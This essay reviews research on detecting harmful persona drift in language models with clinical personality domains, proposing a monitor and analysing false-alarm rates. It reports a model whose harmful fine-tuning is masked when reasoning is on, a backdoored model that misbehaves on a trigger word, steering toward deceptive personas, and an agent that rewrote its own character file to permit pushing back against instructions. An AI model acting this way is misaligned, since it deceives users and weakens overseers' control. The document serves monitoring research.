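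Reasoning can hide drift too. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was only 1.2 points worse than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. A developer who tests such a model only with reasoning on could miss the drift, and customers who turn reasoning off to save money would then encounter it.

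Kaplan's method compares versions of a model rather than moments in a conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift during long coding sessions, some of which ran to thousands of steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't influence the rest of the original session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

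A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the manner of an AI assistant. The coding session lowered the rating by at least 0.3 in 17 of 23 models. Typically, a model named Python as its favourite programming language when it would normally have said it had no preferences. The change appeared early in a session and did not grow steadily. A reminder of about 78 tokens reversed it almost completely in nearly all the models, although other reminders worked as well.

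Lu and colleagues had found that coding keeps a model in character, but their conversations were short, and having a favourite language is a minor departure. The size of the drift also depended on the judge. Across all 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, five judges disagreed even about whether the average change was positive or negative. Having a favourite language is harmless, so this is another case where it would help to measure what kind of change occurred as well as how far the model drifted.

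Wang's *Nautilus Compass* is simpler still. It compares each user message with a list of good and bad working habits and warns the model when the message resembles the bad ones. It never reads the model's replies, so it can only estimate the risk of drift.

### How a detector based on clinical domains could work

The following design is a proposal that combines parts of these methods.

The detector would score each of the five AMPD domains in three ways, following the pattern of *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of how models play economic games. The study measured each trait by a judge's rating of the text, the projection of the model's activity, and the model's choices.

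A developer would run behavioural tests first, because they don't depend on a model's self-reports. The developer would run them on copies of real conversations, as Ding and colleagues did, with reasoning both on and off.

| Domain | Behavioural test | What a rater would look for in transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | The model can gain by misleading someone, and the payoffs vary | Deceit, manipulation, callousness and grandiosity, each with its own score |
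| Disinhibition | A restriction blocks the quickest way to finish a task | Workarounds, and risky assumptions that the model never checks |
| Negative affectivity | A tool is broken, so the task is impossible | Repetition of failed attempts, pleading, spirals of apology |
| Psychoticism | A user's beliefs become stranger over several turns | Strange beliefs, and whether the model or the user introduced them |
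| Detachment | A distressed user asks for support | Cold or dismissive replies |

The design needs separate scores for sycophancy and fabrication because the domain scores would miss them. It also needs facet scores within antagonism, since the model that Berg and Lulla steered became more exploitative without clearly lying more.

The raters would act as informants, reading whole transcripts without seeing the results of the other two measures. Where the developer has access to the model's activations, trait directions would supply the third score. The example replies used to compute each direction should differ only in the domain it is meant to measure.

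Each score would then need a baseline, which should come from the same model instead of from human norms:

z = (current score − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

If a model's antagonism rating averages 0.20 in ordinary conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a rating of 0.45 is 2.5 standard deviations above average (z = 2.5). *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures trait directions on a similar scale, using the original model's answers as the baseline. One fine-tuned version, apparently trained on human-written advice, scored 2.4 standard deviations higher on impoliteness and 1.5 higher on "evil". People who give advice online are often blunt, so the higher "evil" score is probably weak evidence of malice. The paper warns that named directions are not independent psychological assessments.

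The baseline has to match the kind of conversation. Emotional conversations normally move models away from the default character, so a baseline drawn from coding sessions would make nearly every therapy-like conversation look abnormal. The baseline also has to come from a model that was already sound. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a trigger word appears, and its baseline would look normal as long as the word was absent.

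Differences between the three scores are informative. If the score on the antagonism direction rises while behaviour and ratings stay normal, it may reflect the subject of the conversation. If the ratings are normal but the model misleads people for gain in the behavioural test, it may be deceiving them politely. The profile could also guide the choice of safeguards, since recklessness and deceit need different ones.

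None of this shows that the clinical domains are the right traits to measure. A fair trial would run several detectors on the same conversations, including some where the model harmlessly departs from its default persona, such as by playing an angel or a villain in a story the user asked for. The domain scores would have to outperform the Assistant Axis, a single rating of harmfulness, and the three safety traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) that performed as well as Nghiem and colleagues' full seven-trait monitor. Otherwise, they would add clinical vocabulary and extra measurements without improving detection.

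### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if harmful drift is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain harmful drift, and that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). It would flag 90 conversations with harmful drift and 4,995 without it.

| | Harmful drift | No harmful drift | Total |
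|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (about 1.8%) are genuine. At five minutes per flagged conversation, review would take over 420 hours, almost all of it spent on false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

A profile of several traits can make this worse. If each of five domain scores raised its own alarm in 5% of harmless conversations, and these errors were independent, the share of harmless conversations with at least one alarm would be

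1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

That is about 22,600 false alarms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the developer would have to set each domain's threshold for a rate of about 1%, which would make the detector miss more real cases. Scoring all 25 facets separately would make this trade-off worse.

The rarity of harmful cases matters less during training. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. Their best monitor flagged 2% of the 251 safe checkpoints, which meant only five false alarms, all from training runs that later became dangerous. At the same error rates, a monitor checking 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, would raise about 98 genuine alarms and 2,000 false ones.

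A second check on the flagged conversations would help. The trait directions take little enough compute to run on every reply, and the developer could reserve transcript ratings and behavioural tests for conversations that the directions flag. In the invented example, suppose the second check confirms 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 81 genuine alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so roughly 62% would be genuine.

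That calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. Fiction could easily cause false alarms in both, because a villain's lines activate an antagonism direction and also look antagonistic to a rater who overlooks the user's request. The raters would therefore need to see what the user asked for, and the developer would need to include many villains written at users' request when measuring the false alarm rate.

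## Where does the clinical analogy fail?

A developer can judge a monitor for antagonism by its error rates, without deciding what antagonism in a machine is. But people who use clinical language about models often mean more than that a monitor is accurate. "This chatbot is antagonistic" can mean at least four different things, and an objection that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

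| Use of the language | What the claim would be | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Its replies are hostile and deceitful | People who read the replies agree on the words |
| Measuring scale | Its antagonism has risen from 0.20 to 0.45 | A given score means the same amount of the trait each time |
| Causal explanation | It lied because it is antagonistic | Something in the model produces the lie and other antagonistic acts |
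| Diagnosis | It has a personality disorder | It meets the conditions that clinicians set for people |

### What a disorder requires in people

Diagnosis is the easiest of the four to reject, because it requires more than a high trait score. Clark compares the general conditions in the AMPD and ICD-11 and finds that most are near paraphrases of each other. The table lists these conditions with their closest equivalents in a language model.

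| Condition in people | Closest equivalent in a model | Can a model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired identity, self-direction, empathy or intimacy | Unstable answers in character; no response to a user's distress | Only by analogy |
| Inflexible across a broad range of situations | The persona appears in unrelated tasks | Sometimes, after fine-tuning |
| Stable since adolescence or early adulthood (AMPD), or lasting about two years or more (ICD-11) | The persona survives into new conversations | Yes if it is in the weights, no if a prompt produces it |
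| Not due to a drug or another illness | Not due to a prompt or to steering | Yes, but this rules out many induced personas |
| Not normal for the person's age or culture | Not what the user or developer asked for | Yes, for drift |
| Difficulties in relationships, work or other important areas | Unclear, because the harm usually falls on users | Doubtful |

A persona can last without being inflexible. O'Brien and colleagues trained one that persisted across conversations but appeared mainly when the prompt contained a trigger word. Models also don't have anything like an adolescence. Training happens in stages, and early stages can affect later ones, but nobody has norms for what a model should be like halfway through training.

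It is also unclear what would have the disorder. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) reports on an agent that kept a description of its own character in a file. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, while the agent's weights stayed the same. The agent made 12 of the changes itself, including one that gave it the right to push back against instructions. Restoring the old file would undo the new character, so a clinician would have to decide whether the patient was the weights, the conversation or the agent together with its files.

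The most serious mismatch is over who is harmed. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) uses Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it, and leaves open whether anything can harm a machine. A chatbot that manipulates lonely users into staying online may be doing what its training rewarded, without being harmed itself. According to *The new ICD-11 diagnosis of personality disorder in forensic psychiatry*, clinicians do consider the risk of harm to others when they rate severity. But they rate severity only after establishing that there is a disorder.

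These objections matter little for the other uses. A rater can call a reply callous without resolving them, and monitoring a single conversation requires measuring a temporary state, not a lasting trait.

### Six criteria for personality

A disorder of personality presupposes a personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, ask whether language models have one. They take six features that psychologists commonly use to define traits, and review what Big Five studies have found about each:

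- Traits are internal. The evidence is mixed, because some studies find coherent patterns in models' answers and others find that the answers change with the test format.
- Traits are stable over time. There is too little evidence, since studies that got similar scores on repeated tests did not report reliability coefficients.
- Traits are consistent across situations. Models mostly fail here, because their scores follow the prompt and even the conversational partner.
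- Traits differ between individuals. Most models share one socially desirable profile.
- Traits influence behaviour. Prompted traits often do, while self-reported ones often fail to predict it.
- Traits summarise behaviour well. Zierahn and colleagues think this highly implausible, because the Big Five came from words that describe people.

They conclude that models fully meet none of the six. That is a demanding standard, since broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people. Their conclusion about internal traits also rests on questionnaire studies. Steering experiments are better evidence, and they show that something inside a model can make it behave like a villain, even if that something doesn't match a clinical trait.

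The paper is also inconsistent about whether human traits are useful for describing models. It says they are not, in theory or in practice, but then suggests that personality tests could supply a "standardized vocabulary" for how models interact with users. The second position is easier to defend, because a reader can recognise a deceitful reply even if it makes little sense to ask a chatbot to rate the statement "I am the life of the party".

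All six criteria depend on there being a single individual with a single character, but a model can play hundreds of characters. This is a bigger problem for the measuring scale, because a score that changes with the prompt can't describe the model as a whole. It could still describe one persona under fixed conditions.

### Matching a machine's state to a human process

Causal explanations need a stricter test, and Schulz and Scheuber propose one. They start from a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 read stories about traumatic events and then scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire. Its score fell partway back when a relaxation text followed the story. These scores could reflect something like anxiety, but GPT-4 could also have given the same answers just because it had learned from a great deal of text how people respond to trauma and relaxation.

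They set three criteria for claiming that a machine's state matches a psychiatric process:

- Cause: the machine's history changed it. Researchers compare it with an identical copy that did not have that history, and record whether the change survives into a new conversation.
- Alternatives: only a process shared with people explains the change. Researchers have to exclude continuation of familiar text, playing a character, a habit of agreeing, general damage and several other explanations.
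- Correspondence: the change fits one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

Researchers can test whether familiar text explains a result by asking models from other developers to predict it. Schulz and Scheuber did this for the anxiety experiment. Three models predicted both the direction and the size of the rise and fall for a person who read the same texts. GPT-4 may therefore have been in an anxious state or may only have produced a plausible continuation, and the experiment can't show which.

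Prediction doesn't work for a change in the weights, because the input contains no text about the change for another model to read. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", which is the untrained model with the training examples in its context. This would be easy to add to Lulla and colleagues' experiment by putting the roughly 140 Dark Triad answers into GPT-4o's prompt and giving it the SD3. If its scores rose as much as they did after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning result would show nothing beyond the effect of reading the answers.

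Research on learned helplessness shows why correspondence is hard to establish. Dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals that can end the shocks learn to suppress this passivity. Both theories predicted the same behaviour. Researchers finally distinguished between them with an experiment on rats. While the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel, the researchers silenced the brain region that, according to the rival theory, suppresses passivity. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted.

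Callousness would need a similar experiment. Callous people might fail to notice distress, or they might notice it but give it no weight. A callous persona's behavior is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would require intervening on the model's representation of the other person's distress.

Schulz and Scheuber applied their three criteria to 43 published studies, and none met all three. Eleven fully met the cause criterion. No study of a model trained on text had run either test of whether the model was continuing familiar text, and 13 studies contained evidence for an alternative explanation. Three studies compared rival theories, but none reached a conclusive result. Two language models coded the studies and no human checked their coding, so the exact counts are provisional. The criteria are also strict by design, and could reject a genuine match whenever the human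 literature describes the process well enough for a model to predict the result.

Most AI safety research doesn't need to meet this standard. OpenAI, for example, used steering to support the causal claim that the villain feature made GPT-4o give malicious answers. Saying that GPT-4o was malicious in the way an antagonistic patient is would also claim that the two share a process, and nothing in the work on dark personas establishes that.

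### Symptoms that keep each other going

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for taking the analogy more literally. It draws on the network theory of psychopathology, which explains a disorder by the effects that symptoms have on one another. For example, guilt can cause low mood, low mood can cause hopelessness, and hopelessness can deepen the guilt, so the loop continues after its original trigger has gone.

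In the simplest version, two symptoms x and y each pass on a fixed share, w, of their strength:

next x = w × current y

next y = w × current x

If both start at 1 and w is 0.5, they fall to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappear. If w is 1, they stay at 1 with no further push from outside.

The researchers looked for such loops in twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families:

1. They chose twelve symptoms of depression and mania in opposed pairs, such as guilt and lack of remorse, or low self-esteem and grandiosity.
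2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on labelled sentences, so that each symptom had its own feature to measure and steer.
3. They asked each model the same 30 questions about symptoms in 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw only its previous answers to the other 29, so it could not copy its last answer.
4. They steered the model towards one symptom for 25 rounds, then stopped and measured which symptoms stayed active.

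Steering towards one symptom also activated others, mostly from the same disorder, and many of them persisted after the steering stopped. In simulated encounters with another agent, steering Qwen3-32B towards negativity also made its decisions less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant. An instruction to respond normally suppressed symptoms less when several were active than when only one was. This difference grew with model size, as did the number of links between symptoms.

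A simpler explanation for the persistence is that the model still has 29 gloomy answers in its context after the steering stops, and a model that continues the text in its context will write a gloomy thirtieth. If so, the loop depends on the transcript, and a new conversation would presumably end it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues reply that if models were merely keeping their text coherent, a single symptom should resist correction better than a mixture, because one symptom makes for more coherent text. That is debatable, since guilt, hopelessness and low self-esteem belong together, and a prompt expressing all three may describe a depressed character more clearly than a prompt expressing one. They also dismiss the idea of a persona as too loose to test, but experiments that steer a villain feature or use a trigger word do test it. Because they chose their symptoms in opposed pairs, they probably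 built in some of the separation between depression and mania.

They accept that the repeated questionnaire is artificial and that they left out dysfunctions such as impaired attention. Still, their study is a more serious test than giving a chatbot a depression scale, because they made predictions about the model's internal activity that could have proved false.

Even if the interpretation is right, it is awkward for trait models. The mania symptoms include grandiosity, hostility and lack of remorse, which a clinician would place under antagonism, and risk-seeking, which belongs with disinhibition. In a network, though, antagonism doesn't have to be the cause of the symptoms grouped under it. The word would name a group of features that tend to activate each other. It would still be useful for description, and perhaps as a scale, but "it lied because it is antagonistic" would mostly restate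 the behavior rather than explain it.

### Disputes about the human models

Psychologists also disagree about personality pathology in humans. *The associations between personality functioning (Criterion A) and pathological personality traits*, Jens Thimm's meta-analysis of 47 samples, found considerable overlap between the AMPD's two main criteria, impairment and traits. Overall impairment correlated at 0.64 with detachment, 0.63 with negative affectivity, 0.57 with psychoticism, 0.55 with disinhibition and 0.44 with antagonism.

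Thimm could not determine why Criterion A and the traits overlap, but lists several possibilities. Most of the studies measured both by self-report, and some of the questions cover the same topics, such as self-esteem. One may also cause the other. For example, having little capacity for empathy may make a person callous. Some psychologists would drop Criterion A and judge severity from the traits. Others reply that extreme traits are at least as common in some other mental disorders, and that how people understand their own lives is not a trait. Clark, whom Psychiatric News names as chair of the workgroup revising the diagnosis, broadly favours the AMPD but reports no consensus on how much the two should overlap.

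The lowest correlations with impairment matter most for harmful personas. Manipulativeness correlated with impairment at only 0.26, so the two share about 7% of their variance. Depressivity, or feeling down and hopeless, correlated at 0.68, which is about 46% shared variance. A person can evidently manipulate others and still function quite well. A developer who ranked personas by a measure of impairment like Criterion A might therefore worry more about a hopeless persona than a charming, manipulative one.

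Zavlis objects more radically that extreme traits occur in virtually every mental disorder and so can't define one kind of disorder. On average, neuroticism is raised by 1.71 standard deviations in disorders such as depression and anxiety but by 0.56 in personality disorders. For disinhibition, the figures are 1.09 in substance use disorders and 0.22 in personality disorders. These averages come from different meta-analyses, so the comparison is rough. Antagonism and detachment are the only traits linked more strongly to personality disorders than to other disorders, and Zavlis regards both as problems in relationships. Zavlis tentatively proposes calling many personality disorders "relational disorders" and reserving "personality trait disorder" for any lasting mental disorder.

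If Zavlis is right, a trait profile cannot establish that a person has a personality disorder, let alone that a chatbot does, but it could still be a useful description. The committee redesigning the DSM defends its categories in a similar way. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM*, the committee accepts that they are not natural kinds but argues that clinicians have to choose among a limited set of options. Developers also have to make such choices, such as whether to withdraw a model, and might reasonably use traits for the same practical reason.

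### Patients' diagnoses as labels for machines

Describing dangerous software with the names of psychiatric conditions could add to the stigma patients face, though nobody appears to have measured whether it does. The worry is reasonable because the comparison misrepresents most patients. In the Hungarian PID-5 study, patients were barely more antagonistic than healthy people but far more distressed, whereas headlines about "borderline" or "psychopathic" chatbots suggest that patients are more antagonistic than distressed.

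Lee, Hwang and colleagues say they do not intend their terms to trivialise or stigmatise mental illness, but they can't control how other people use them. Clinicians, patients and the public also come to treat diagnoses as fixed, according to *Initial strategy for the future of DSM* (2026), which suggests that adding dimensions may help to prevent this.

This is a reason to use facet names such as "deceitful" and "callous", which are ordinary words for conduct and don't pick out a group of patients. "Narcissist" and "psychopath" suggest patients even when a researcher means only a high score. "Psychoticism" is probably the worst of the domain names, because it brings to mind people with psychosis when the behavior at issue is an AI encouraging a user's delusions.

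Medical language can also flatter developers. An illness is usually nobody's fault, whereas xAI wrote the instructions that it later blamed for Grok's posts.

### Schemes that classify by cause

A trait score doesn't show where the trait came from, even in people. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* gives the example of rigid perfectionism, which may reflect temperament or compensate for a feeling of inadequacy, and notes that the two cases may need different treatment. The same problem arose with Grok's hostile posts, which may have come from compliance.

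*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) tries to solve this problem by classifying AI misbehaviour by cause. It provides a 13-section format for case reports, modelled on doctors' case reports, and rates the model on four axes: its "Core" (the weights), its "Shell" (the instructions it runs under), the fit between the two, and the context. A model that invents facts because its training data were wrong would get a different label from one that does so because its prompt demands a confident answer. For AI models, this is better than the AMPD's approach because it helps identify a repair.

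The evidence for the answers is thin. M-CARE has 20 cases, all from one research group, and eight of them come from a single agent's reports about itself on a social platform. M-CARE attributes seven cases, its largest category, to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the replies that people prefer. Five of those seven rest on the same agent's self-reports.

One of them is "Clarification Aversion Syndrome". The agent reported that it received 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and asked no clarifying questions. The agent itself suggested the cause. Adding an instruction to ask questions reportedly eliminated the rework over ten days. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis, because Jeong says a new prompt is at best palliative when the fault lies in the weights.

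M-CARE's best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, but this fell to about 20% when one was instructed to be aggressive and the other to avoid losing. This is good evidence that instructions can override a model's default behavior, but few people doubted that they could.

Jeong also ranks five games by how strongly instructions affected play, but this ranking is less reliable. The chosen measures changed by similar amounts in Avalon (0.22), Codenames (0.22) and chess (0.24), yet after rescaling, the published index values are 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. Jeong cautions against reading much into the distances between games but calls the order robust. Without the rescaling, however, chess would rank slightly ahead of the other two.

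M-CARE uses clinical names such as "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback" and "Context Anosognosia" (anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of their own illness). Jeong uses these terms "analogically, not literally", but intends the categories they belong to as causal explanations. *Model Medicine*, the wider programme, claims a "structural isomorphism" between maintaining AI models and practising medicine, and divides the subject into 15 subdisciplines. Jeong acknowledges that the programme's index of model temperament lacks validation beyond a few initial cases and that its account of treatment is entirely theoretical.

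These schemes are built around a better question than the trait models are, but so far the evidence for them is no better. They do lead to a testable prediction. A fault that comes from the model's instructions should disappear when the instructions are removed, while one that comes from the weights should remain.
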